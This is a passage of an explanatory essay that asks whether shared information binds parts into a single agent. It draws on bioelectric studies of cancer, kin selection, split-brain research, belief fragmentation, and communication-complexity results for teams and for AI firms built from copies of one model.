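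Other experiments bear more directly on what makes a group of cells one individual. The disc of cells from which an embryo develops usually produces one body, but temporarily disrupting communication between the cells can make it produce several joined bodies. In tadpoles, electrical disruption sometimes makes pigment cells behave like melanoma, a skin cancer. Chance determines which tadpoles change, but within each tadpole either all the pigment cells change or none do. The cells evidently don't change independently, because if ten cells each had an independent 50% chance of changing, all or none of them would change in only about one tadpole in 500.

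Levin's most ambitious application of the idea is to cancer. He argues that a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but its self has shrunk to a single cell because it has lost electrical contact with its neighbours. It therefore treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Its self also shrinks in time. Healthy human tissue can maintain a body for about 100 years, while a tumour may kill the body, and itself, within a year.

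This account predicts that disrupting communication will cause tumour-like growth even in cells without genetic damage, and that restoring it will suppress tumours. Experiments on tadpoles support both predictions. When researchers reduced the voltage across the membranes of a particular group of cells, genetically normal pigment cells began to spread like a cancer. Other researchers gave tadpoles human genes that normally cause tumours, and prevented the tumours by increasing the voltage, sometimes with light.

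However, the voltage experiments may have changed more than the connections between cells. Voltage opens and closes gap junctions, but Levin notes that it also influences how cells multiply and specialise. Placing physical barriers between cells, which can also cause cancer without prior genetic damage, is closer to a direct test of disconnection. But a barrier may also block chemical signals that never pass through gap junctions. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the gap junctions are open.

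### The same genes in every cell

Evolutionary biologists usually explain cooperation among a body's cells by their genetic similarity, which exists before the cells exchange any signals. Nearly all the cells of an animal descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry almost identical genes. A skin cell has no descendants outside the body, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes. Natural selection can therefore favour genes that make skin cells work, and if necessary die, for the rest of the body.

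The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the general principle as a rule. Selection favours an act that costs one individual c and benefits another by b if

rb > c

where r measures how closely related they are. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, r has to exceed 1/3. Clones have an r of 1, so they pass easily. The condition for two cells whose gains leak into each other has the same form, with s/(1 − s) in place of r. Measuring how much cells cooperate therefore cannot reveal whether shared genes or shared consequences are responsible.

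A body's cells stay closely related because each new body starts from a single cell. Suppose one cell in ten is a cheat, and cheats divide fast enough to double the ratio of cheats to cooperators in each lifetime. If every new body started from a large sample of its parent's cells, the share of cheats would rise from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. If each new body starts from one cell, 18% of the first generation of offspring contain only cheats and the rest contain none. The all-cheat bodies fail because they have no cooperators to exploit, and their cheats die with them.

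New mutations can still produce cheats during a lifetime, but the body has defences against them. Damaged cells may destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of the other abnormal cells. On this account, a cancer is a line of cheats that has escaped these defences. It can kill its host because selection among the cells of one body favours those that multiply fastest now, even if they all die later as a result. Levin attributes the same short-sightedness to a smaller self, so the fact that cancers destroy themselves doesn't favour either explanation.

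### A game in which players can merge

Kaveh, Veller and Nowak (2016), in *Games of multicellularity*, model a life cycle in which a cell divides and its descendants stay attached until the group reaches a certain size and releases single cells again. The cells in a group play a game and reproduce in proportion to what they earn. If cells always copy themselves exactly, every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. In the database game, cooperators then earn 2 each and defectors earn 0, so cooperators multiply faster, although no cell has learned anything about another and every cell remains a separate player.

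In contrast, *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity* (Shreesha, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players can change size by merging and splitting. The players occupy positions in space and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is much closer to Levin's picture, in which the number of selves has to be explained.

In any game of this kind, a lot depends on the rule for merging. Suppose two cells become one player that receives the sum of their payoffs. It gets 4 if both halves cooperate, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so it makes both cooperate. The single payoff, rather than anything the cells learned about each other, removes the dilemma between them. Two such merged players that meet once, with the stakes doubled, still face the dilemma, because each does better by defecting. This fits Levin's claim that a larger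 self is just as selfish as a small one.

The rule for splitting matters too. Suppose half of a merged player can break away at the last moment, defect against the other half and keep what it earns. It then gets 3 instead of its equal share of 2, so merging protects the other half no more than a promise would. If the penalty for breaking away is more than 1, it does better by staying. Merged players might therefore do well in a simulation because merging is productive or because leaving is penalized. To support the argument from shared information, a simulation would have to start with separate payoffs and show that sharing signals leads the players to act on a single shared payoff.

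### Bodies made from strangers

Since the cells of a normal body share both genes and signals, separating the two explanations requires cells that share only one of them. In simplified form, the predictions are:

| Cells | Gap junctions | If shared signals unite interests | If shared genes unite interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Open | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Clones | Blocked | Conflict | Cooperation, perhaps badly coordinated |
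| Unrelated | Open | Cooperation | Conflict |
| Unrelated | Blocked | Conflict | Conflict |

The flatworm and tadpole experiments altered signals among cells with the same genes. The flatworm cells kept cooperating, but some of the tadpoles' pigment cells began to behave like cancer cells. Unrelated cells with open gap junctions would be a better test, especially over many generations, so that any cheats had time to spread.

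Some natural bodies partly fit this description. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (Jahan, Larsen et al., 2022) discusses organisms that form when scattered cells come together, and so may include non-relatives. The best-known examples are social amoebae. They live alone until food runs out, then gather into a body in which roughly a fifth of the cells die to form a stalk and most of the others become spores at the top. When different strains mix, some contribute less than their share to the stalk and more to the spores. The cells coordinate well enough to build a complicated structure, but they still compete over which ones die. However, the amoebae have no gap junctions, so Levin could reply that they share too little information.

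Cooperation among such cells may not depend on close kinship or a shared interior. Nadell, Foster and Xavier (2010), in *Emergence of Spatial Structure in Cell Groups and the Evolution of Cooperation*, explain that cooperative cells struggle when mixed with cells that use what they produce without contributing, and do better when most of their neighbours also cooperate. *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* simulates a fixed line of cooperators and a fixed line of cheats. When new groups formed from cells already close together, cooperators survived more often than cheats and colonised new habitats faster, even without predators. *Differential Adhesion between Moving Particles* considers a harder case, in which groups break up and unrelated cells form new ones every generation. It proposes that social groups could evolve through differences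 in how strongly cells stick together.

The ancestors of our own cells formed a much closer connection than a gap junction provides. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how two kinds of simple cell combined to form the complex cells that make up animals and plants. One became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and the two have shared an interior for more than a billion years.

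Even so, some conflict remains. Most flowering plants pass on mitochondria through seeds but not through pollen. Some mitochondria carry genes that prevent the plant from making pollen, which doesn't hinder the mitochondria's spread and may leave more resources for seeds. The plant's other genes do spread through pollen, and in many species some of them have evolved to restore pollen production. The two sets of genes share the same cells but still conflict where they have different routes into the next generation. This is strong evidence that sharing contents is not enough, over evolutionary time, to align interests.

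It is weaker evidence about what happens within one lifetime, the subject of most of Levin's experiments. Levin presents his view as complementary to the evolutionary one, and the two fit together fairly well. Common descent can explain why a cell that closes its channels usually gains nothing by it in the long run, and open channels can explain how billions of cells build one hand. But if that is right, signals unite cells whose interests were mostly aligned already, whereas two firms that connect their computers have no common descent to align their interests.

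### Too much sharing

A body also needs its cells to behave differently. After a flatworm is cut in two, cells that were neighbours before the cut have to build a head on one fragment and a tail on the other. Levin infers that they must find out where they are by communicating with the rest of their fragment. He warns that too little sharing fails to join parts into a self, while too much produces a "homogenous soup" without distinct parts. Each smaller self inside a body lasts only while it restricts what flows in from its neighbours.

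The pattern of connections between units matters as well as their number. *Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) approaches the origin of new individuals through connectionism, the study of how networks of simple units learn and compute. A network's behavior depends on which units affect which others, and how strongly. Suppose a network has to reject a coupling if its two halves differ in size. One unit detects whether the left half is large, and another detects whether the right half is. Adding up their signals isn't enough, because the network must accept a total of zero or two but reject a total of one. It needs a further unit that responds to the combination of signals. If the same units were all connected but not arranged this way, they could share every signal and still accept mismatched couplings.

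The pattern of interaction can itself evolve. Tudge, Jackson, Watson and colleagues (2015) modelled a population in which selection acts on how much individuals interact with their own kind. Selection increased this tendency only while the population contained both cooperators and defectors, which makes sense because the choice of partner hardly matters if everyone behaves alike. When individuals faced several dilemmas at once, selection could continue long enough to resolve even a prisoner's dilemma.

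### Prices as glue

Levin's group has also looked outside biology for a signal that binds a collective. In *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities*, Lyons and Levin (2024) propose the price system, which lets each member of an economy form plans compatible with everyone else's. They argue that any signal that binds parts into a problem-solving collective must solve the same kind of problem in broadly the same way, so prices can serve as a general model of such signals.

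Suppose a storm destroys a forest and the price of oak doubles. A furniture maker switches to pine, and a builder who still needs oak can buy some. Neither needs to know about the storm. Like calcium in a cell, the higher price doesn't show where the problem started, but it prompts a useful response from everyone it reaches.

But prices leave the traders' interests separate. The builder still wants cheap oak, and the owner of a surviving forest still wants it to be expensive. The price also works by summarising thousands of people's circumstances in one number, so they can keep the details to themselves. If prices are the model for every signal that binds a collective, a collective can solve problems without its members merging or even knowing much about one another.

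Prices also omit harms to people who take no part in the trade, such as villagers downstream of a sawmill that pollutes their river. Economists call these harms externalities. In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) look for remedies in how living things keep themselves stable. A coupled cell that injures its neighbour is itself affected within seconds, but the sawmill's owner may never be affected by the pollution.

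## What do split brains and divided minds show?

When experimenters disrupted the electrical signals among a tadpole's cells, some began to behave like cancer cells. If shared information also holds a human mind together, cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain might leave two agents with different goals. Surgeons have done something close to this experiment while treating severe epilepsy.

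### Showing a picture to half a brain

The corpus callosum is a bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's left and right hemispheres. Cutting it stops seizures from spreading between them. Sperry (1977) recalls in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* that doctors who tested patients in the 1940s found no consistent effects on their behaviour. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found effects by giving information to one hemisphere at a time. Their method relies on how the brain connects to the eyes, hands and mouth.

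1. If a person stares at a dot, whatever appears to the left of it goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever appears to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Experimenters show a picture for only a fraction of a second, so that the eyes have no time to move.
2. Each hemisphere mainly controls the hand on the opposite side of the body.
3. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

An experimenter can therefore choose which hemisphere receives a picture and which one has to respond. Split-brain patients can name a picture that appears on the right. When it appears on the left, they typically say they saw nothing, yet their left hand can pick the matching object out of a group. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the field's main dispute, describes a patient called Joe. After the word "Texas" appeared on the left, Joe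 drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but had no idea why. Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient who can't name an unseen comb in their left hand but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

In experiments on monkeys, polarising filters let each hemisphere see a different picture in the same place. One hemisphere saw food appear when the monkey chose a circle over a cross, and the other saw food appear when it chose the cross. Sperry reports that each hemisphere learned its own rule. The hemispheres then disagreed about which shape to choose, but only because they had learned different ways to get the same food.

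### How often the hands fight

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem surprisingly normal. According to de Haan and colleagues, patients say they feel unchanged, and they behave normally in company apart from some incidents soon after surgery, though nobody has systematically observed their daily lives in much detail.

Some patients have an "alien hand", which acts outside the control of the person who is speaking. *Alien Hand*, a review of research on the condition, describes a series of 15 patients, three of whom had a persistent alien hand. All three were left-handed and used both hemispheres for language, which is unusual, so this rate may not apply to other patients.

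The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a woman whose hands gave conflicting answers to a question. Asked how many seizures she had had since her operation, she held up two fingers of her right hand, and her left hand forced them down. She then raised three fingers on her right hand and one on her left, and the hands fought until she burst into tears. Even in this conflict, both hemispheres may have been trying to give the correct answer while disagreeing about the number.

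### Which hand can answer

*Split brain* (Pinto et al., 2017) challenged the textbook account with a study of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they always knew when something had appeared, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity far more often than chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even when they were confident of their answers.

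The side on which a picture appeared did matter. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures with each other when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures with words when they appeared on the right. If the left hand and the voice belonged to separate observers, each should do better with pictures its own hemisphere saw.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, reply that two separate observers could produce these results if

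- either hemisphere can guide either hand in simple pointing,
- deeper parts of the brain, which the surgery leaves intact, carry rough information about location, or
- one hemisphere gives the other a cue, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face.

A patient known as L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Similarly, Joe guessed digits aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. With good guesses, this takes at most four attempts. Volz and colleagues point out that Pinto's team did not report response times for spoken answers, which might have revealed a slow method like these.

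They also warn that two hemispheres taking turns with one hand can look like one mind. When a patient known as J.W. saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but he never drew the food.

### What one centimetre preserved

A recent group of patients allowed a more graded test, because surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in some and only partly in others. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned the patients' brains and gave them simple bedside tests. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four of the six adults had a complete cut, one had about 62% of the structure intact, and one, known as BT, had about 10%. BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped about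 a centimetre short because an artery was becoming congested.

The scans measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together at rest. In the four patients with a complete cut, the hemispheres were much less coordinated than in 100 healthy adults. In BT and the other patient with a partial cut, they were about as coordinated as in the healthy group.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports bedside test results for BT and three patients with a complete callosotomy. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on the same hand or the other one. In another, patients had to name objects by touch.

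| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The experimenters gave TJ only one object in her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there, although she had located touches on that hand perfectly. BT also counted fingers correctly on both sides of his visual field, and in nine of ten trials he could tell whether the numbers on the two sides matched. Bekir and colleagues had expected the remaining fibres, at the back, to preserve only visual integration.

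Bekir and colleagues take the other patients' failures as evidence against the unified responding that Pinto's team reported. But the numbers are small. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which counts as a failure only because five trials are too few to rule out luck. The two studies also used different tests, so the patients in one might have done better on the tasks in the other.

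It is unclear why BT did so well. Other patients with only the back section left failed some tasks, but they were tested within six months of surgery, while BT had had about six years to recover. His brain may have rerouted its signals, or he may have kept just enough fibres to pass some threshold. Sperry knew of animal experiments in which a strand of the same width, also at the back, was enough for the hemispheres to combine what they saw.

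A small channel can support a lot of integration if the parts have no reason to mislead each other. The split-brain patient L.B., for example, identified one of eight numbers by silent counting. By contrast, a sales department that wants production to make too much can write a thousand pages and convey only whether demand is high or low.

### One agent, two or something in between

Researchers still disagree about how many agents a split brain contains. Sperry concluded that the surgery leaves two conscious minds. Volz and colleagues agree that the right hemisphere has a separate stream of consciousness. Part of their evidence is that split-brain patients can search a display about twice as fast when it is divided between the two sides of the visual field, while healthy people search it no faster.

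Others think there is still one agent, whose information no longer fits together. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of sync. They note that when healthy people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks the objects in its half of the visual field, yet the person experiences a single scene. Separate processing therefore doesn't prove there are two minds. Some philosophers suggest that there may be no whole number of agents, or that two agents share some experiences and decisions but not others.

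In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter (2018) argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere supports its own consciousness, thought and control of action, but neither of the two resulting thinkers can tell itself apart from the other. The one that speaks uses "I" for whatever either has done. Schechter observes that a patient may ask "Why did I do that?" about the left hand's action, but never says that somebody else did it. The two thinkers make themselves into one person by each identifying with the whole patient.

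On this account, the thinkers are united partly because each is mistaken about whose actions are whose. Levin made a similar claim about cells that can't tell their own signals from their neighbours'. The same wouldn't be true of two departments that can read each other's files, because each would still know which files were its own.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test of whether the hemispheres make independent decisions. A patient would answer each question by choosing one of four options and imagining a particular activity to indicate the choice. Researchers would then try to read the choice from scans of each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents choosing at random would match on all of five questions about once in a thousand attempts. The questions would have to be arbitrary, because two agents with the same tastes would give the same answer to a question about their favourite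 food.

### What the two halves want

The hemispheres' aims matter more to the argument from shared information than the number of streams of experience. The best evidence that their aims can differ comes from a boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could not speak but could spell answers with Scrabble letters. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) asked him questions aloud with the key words missing, and showed those words only to his right hemisphere. When they asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but in speech he said he would be a draftsman.

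LeDoux and colleagues also asked each of P.S.'s hemispheres to rate words. In the first test, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. The second test, about a month later, used sixteen personally significant words. The two hemispheres gave identical ratings for twelve of them and differed by more than one step on a five-point scale for only one. Even their ratings of "drafting" differed by only one step. P.S. was calm on the day his hemispheres agreed and hard to manage on the day they didn't. The researchers suggest that disagreement between the hemispheres made him anxious, but with only two days to compare, a bad mood could explain both his behaviour and his ratings.

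Sperry found similar agreement in L.B., whose right hemisphere gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a thumbs-down to Hitler, in line with what he said aloud. Emotions also crossed between the hemispheres through the brain stem. When L.B.'s right hemisphere saw a picture of him, he grinned sheepishly, but his speech showed that his left hemisphere didn't know what the picture was.

Losing the main channel between the hemispheres thus damages coordination, but it seldom produces two agents with opposed goals. The hemispheres remember many years of the same life, and the body's ordinary movements let each see most of what the other sees. They also share the consequences of what they do, much like cells whose gains and losses spread to each other. Food taken by either hand, for example, goes to the same stomach. P.S. might have wanted two careers, but one body could hardly have pursued both fully.

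Because the surgery leaves all these links in place, we can't tell from it which of them matters most. A defender of the argument from shared information could reply that the hemispheres formed their common aims while they were fully connected. People born without a corpus callosum provide some evidence against this, since Sperry notes that early tests found no consistent symptoms in them either. But their brains may have developed other connections. The evidence therefore counts most clearly against the idea that parts need a large, continuous flow of information to keep aims they already share.

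### A street and a railway

People with an intact corpus callosum also fail to combine everything they know. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so at most two of these beliefs could be true. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he explains that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction and another the railway's. Both included the belief that the street and railway were parallel, but he never reasoned from the two fragments together.

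Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that to explain what people do, one must specify both what information they have and when each piece is available to them. They ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who can't think of one would recognise "dreamt" at once as an English word. The information is available to these people for recognising the word but not for finding it.

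*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* uses the same approach to represent one state of mind by a family of probability functions, one for each condition in which the person might choose. If the person wants the same things in every condition, the probabilities in the expected-utility formula change with the condition, but the utility function does not.

Suppose somebody had offered Lewis a ticket that paid £10 if the railway ran within 20 degrees of north–south. While thinking about trains, he might have been 95% sure that it did, so the ticket would have been worth £9.50 to him and he would have paid £9 for it. While thinking about shops on Nassau Street, he might have inferred that the railway ran east–west, like the street. If he then gave the ticket only a 5% chance of paying out, it would have been worth 50p to him, and he would have sold it for £1. He would have lost £8 without learning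 anything in between, and somebody could have repeated the trick for as long as he kept the fragments apart. Yet he would have wanted the same thing all along, which was more money. (Language models also sometimes fail to combine facts that they can state separately.)

### Missing access and conflicting aims

Parts with different aims can also make inconsistent choices, and an observer may not be able to tell whether the parts differ in their aims or their information. When a firm's purchasing department pays £10 to save an hour and its shipping department gives up an hour to save £5, there are at least two possible explanations. Both departments might want the same balance of speed and cost but have different probabilities, because only purchasing knows that an important customer is waiting. Or both might know about the customer but have different utility functions, because shipping's manager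 earns a bonus for cutting costs.

The firm can find out by giving both departments the same information and seeing whether they still disagree. If shipping didn't know about the customer, a phone call would stop it from giving up the hour. If the bonus is the cause, the firm will have to change it or overrule the manager.

Joining fragments is the most direct repair for incoherence that comes from missing access, because nobody has to give up anything they want. Lewis didn't need to bargain with himself or threaten himself with punishment. Once his fragments came together, he could no longer accept both prices for the ticket. But bringing contradictory beliefs together doesn't show which of them is wrong. Lewis ended up believing that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, which was not a belief in either fragment, so he may also have needed outside evidence, such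 as a map.

Some philosophers doubt these fragments exist. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that in the contexts where philosophers usually invoke fragments, the term doesn't refer to anything psychologically real. If that is right, "joining the fragments" only describes a person becoming more consistent, without explaining how it happens. The explanation is easier to defend for a firm with two databases, because somebody can find both and connect them.

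A person can also make a bad choice while using all the relevant information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a weak chess player who knows the rules and can see where every piece stands. These facts determine that one move is better than another, but the player chooses the worse one. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* therefore treats processing limits as a separate explanation from fragmentation. Telling the player the rules again wouldn't help, but more time to think might.

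## Does it pay a capable system to integrate its parts?

Integrating David Lewis's fragments would have protected him from losing money on the railway ticket. According to the argument's fourth premise, integration generally benefits a system in this way, so the most capable systems should be the most integrated. Whether it does depends on how much the parts gain from knowing more, and on the resources they need to send, read and use the information.

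### Teams with one goal

The case for integration is strongest for what economists call a team. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner studied groups whose members have the same interests and beliefs but make decisions with different information. In such a group, extra information that costs nothing can't do harm.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that full communication is never worse than the alternatives for teams that act over many steps, as long as communication is free. If all the members tell one another everything they observe, each can work out what it would have heard under any other arrangement, including one in which some members stay silent or lie, and can act as it would have acted then.

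The two departments that watched a coin land before agreeing to share a bonus did lose by it, but the guarantee didn't cover them because they wanted different things. It also doesn't cover competing teams. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives a two-team example in which every member does worse when they all have perfect information than when nobody has any information.

### Two robots and a floor

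Sharing information can also make it much easier to work out what a team should do. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, mention two robots that push a box together, each with access only to its own sensors. A planner has to give each robot, in advance, a policy that specifies an action for every sequence of observations the robot might make. The planner wants the pair of policies with the highest expected reward.

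Computer scientists classify such problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n².
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long the calculation takes.
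- NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. The solution may itself be exponentially long, and finding it may take far longer than checking it.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more robots with separate observations is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP. No method can therefore solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of n, the size of the problem, and the best methods probably take doubly exponential time. Planning for a single robot with imperfect sensors is PSPACE-complete, and known methods take exponential time. When n is 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power of 1,024 has 309 digits.

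The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor of a million by a million squares, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two squares are picked at random, and each robot is told one of them and names a tile for it. The robots fail if their tiles break a rule, for example if neighbouring squares get tiles that don't match. Neither robot knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for all trillion squares. Picking the two squares takes only about 80 coin tosses, so a short description can specify a puzzle this large.

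If the robots could tell each other their squares, they would only have to choose two tiles that fit together. Pynadath and Tambe proved a general version of this. When communication is free and complete, planning for a team becomes the same problem as planning for one agent that has all the team's sensors, so it is in PSPACE. If the combined observations always reveal the exact state of the world, it is even in P. (Both papers' results date from the early 2000s.)

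These savings are large, but they require that sending messages carries no penalty. If it may carry one, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, and the planner also has to decide when a message is worth sending. Communication also makes planning no easier when every member already sees everything, or when no member sees anything. The results concern the hardest cases. If two robots clean separate rooms, for example, a planner can treat them as two small problems without connecting the robots.

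### Creatures in mazes and people in groups

Some researchers have found a correlation between integration and performance. In 2011, Jeffrey Edlund and colleagues reported on simulated creatures that evolved over thousands of generations to find their way through a simple environment. The creatures' phi, a measure of integration from integrated information theory, rose as they became fitter. In 2018, David Engel and Thomas Malone applied phi to human groups. They found that four-person groups with higher phi did better on a wide range of tasks, and that groups of Wikipedia editors with higher phi produced better articles.

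These are correlations, and more able people might both interact more and do better work. If so, connecting a weak group more closely wouldn't make it strong. Among the simulated creatures, measures of ordinary information processing also rose with fitness, so integration may have been just one of several things that improved together.

Phi also differs from what the argument means by integration. Phi is high when parts both affect one another and do different things, so a group whose members all had the same complete information and reacted to it identically could score low. The findings therefore support connecting specialised parts more than they support giving every part all the information.

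### A firm made of copies

Even if integration improves performance, people may find it too expensive. Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that the cost of coordinating humans grows faster than their number. Companies therefore stop growing at some point, even in industries where a larger company could produce more cheaply.

Dai then imagines a company whose workers are all AIs that share its chief executive's values. Such a company would avoid nearly all the costs of differing values, such as the cost of auditing staff. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. A country that foresaw this might put all its productive resources under a single AI to out-compete its rivals.

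In this account, shared aims come first and make communication easy, whereas the argument from shared information starts with communication and expects shared aims to follow. The account gives a good reason to expect copies of one system to integrate, but a much weaker reason to expect it of AIs that rival companies have built for different purposes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the mechanics in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A company could copy its best AI engineer, or a successful team, thousands of times. A central AI could send out specialised copies of itself and then absorb what they learned, either from summaries or through direct changes to the numbers that determine its behaviour. The copies could exchange their internal representations instead of words, and Patel expects almost no misunderstandings between them. He is only 25% sure that this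 roughly describes how such companies will work.

Patel doesn't think the result must be one giant company. A company that plans everything internally still needs an outside measure of success, such as profit, or its plans may stop matching what customers want. He also expects a wider gap between the AI workers, who would know everything about the company, and its shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. Easier communication doesn't always favour larger companies, because it also helps companies buy from outsiders.

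### The cost of reading

Digital workers can copy a file almost for free, but they still have to process it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token costs some computing power. Suppose a company can afford a million tokens for a project. If one agent does the job, it can spend them all on the work. If ten agents do it, and each writes a report of 5,000 tokens that the other nine read, the reports use

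10 × 5,000 + 10 × 9 × 5,000 = 500,000 tokens

or half the budget. With 20 agents, the reports alone would cost two million. Summaries of 500 tokens would reduce the cost for ten agents to 50,000.

The company might still choose ten agents because they finish sooner, or because each is better at its own part of the job. It can also afford more reports as computing gets cheaper. But the cost of having every agent read every other agent's reports grows with the square of the number of agents. If tokens become 100 times cheaper, the same money pays for a fully integrated team only ten times as large.

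Reading also takes time. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts how Marschak and Radner examined how much information a team should gather when fuller information arrives later. Suppose a warehouse forecasts demand at nine shops. Each shop whose report it ignores adds 1 to its expected squared error. Compiling each report takes an hour, and each hour of delay adds 0.1 to the error for every shop whose report it uses. The total error is 9 with no reports and 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 with all nine. The warehouse does best with five, for an error of 4 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5. It should leave the other four reports unread even though all the shops want its forecast to be right.

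### The price of agreement

Parts could avoid reading everything by exchanging only their conclusions. Rational parties with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep announcing their estimates, but this is of little use if it takes too long. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* works out how long the conversation has to be.

Suppose two departments estimate a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a machine will break down this month. They want their estimates to differ by no more than ε, except with probability δ. Aaronson proved that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is

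1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages

The proof tracks the average of each department's squared estimate over all the situations they might be in. This average rises as a department learns more, because better-informed estimates are more spread out. While the departments still disagree too much and too often, each message leaves the listener's average more than δε², or 0.001, above the speaker's. The average can't exceed 1, so that much disagreement can't last beyond 1,000 messages.

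This limit is the same whether the departments have a hundred records each or a billion. They also don't need to send exact numbers. If they say only "high", "medium" or "low", each message takes two bits, so the total number of bits is also of the order of 1/(δε²). Aaronson's proof for this version allows about three million messages in the example, which come to less than a megabyte. He had expected the length of the conversation to explain why honest, rational people disagree, but concluded that it doesn't.

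But two parties can agree after little communication partly because they don't have to share everything they know. The two departments that each knew the size of one half of a coupling agreed on a probability of 0.5 without learning anything. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that two parties agree on is approximately correct. Aaronson's result therefore shows that parts can reach a common estimate of one quantity with little communication, which is much less than reaching a common state.

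It can also be hard to work out what a message implies. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, that exponent is of the order of a billion. He admitted this was not practical, though he expected others to improve on it.

With more than two agents, Aaronson's limit also depends on how they are connected. For N agents, it is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the most steps a message needs to get from any agent to any other. If 100 agents communicate through a central one, d is 2 and the limit is around 400,000 messages. If each can only pass messages to the next agent in a ring, d is 99 and the limit is nearly a billion.

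Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers agents who have to agree about many tasks and may start with different priors. With M tasks and N agents, he proved that any method needs at least of the order of

MN² log(1/ε) bits

in the worst case. An increase from ten agents and ten tasks to a thousand of each multiplies this by a million. For agents with limited computing power, he also calculated how much work one particular method might require. Even for two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose standards of agreement, the answer was a number with about 19 trillion digits. That is an upper limit for one method, so a better method might need far less. The minimum number of bits is a firmer obstacle, because it applies to every method and to agents with unlimited computing power.

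Nayebi counts humans among the agents and advises seeking agreement on a short list of objectives instead of on everything people value. The same advice would suit a composite agent, because its parts can save a great deal of effort by agreeing only on the questions that affect their joint decisions.

Agents can also communicate less by choosing carefully what to say. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who keep telling each other which action they expect to be best may need arbitrarily many bits, even in games where a short conversation of another kind would be enough. Aaronson found a case in which two agents need nearly 1/ε² messages if they announce their exact estimates, but only one short message each if they add noise to what they send.

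### Rooms with thick walls

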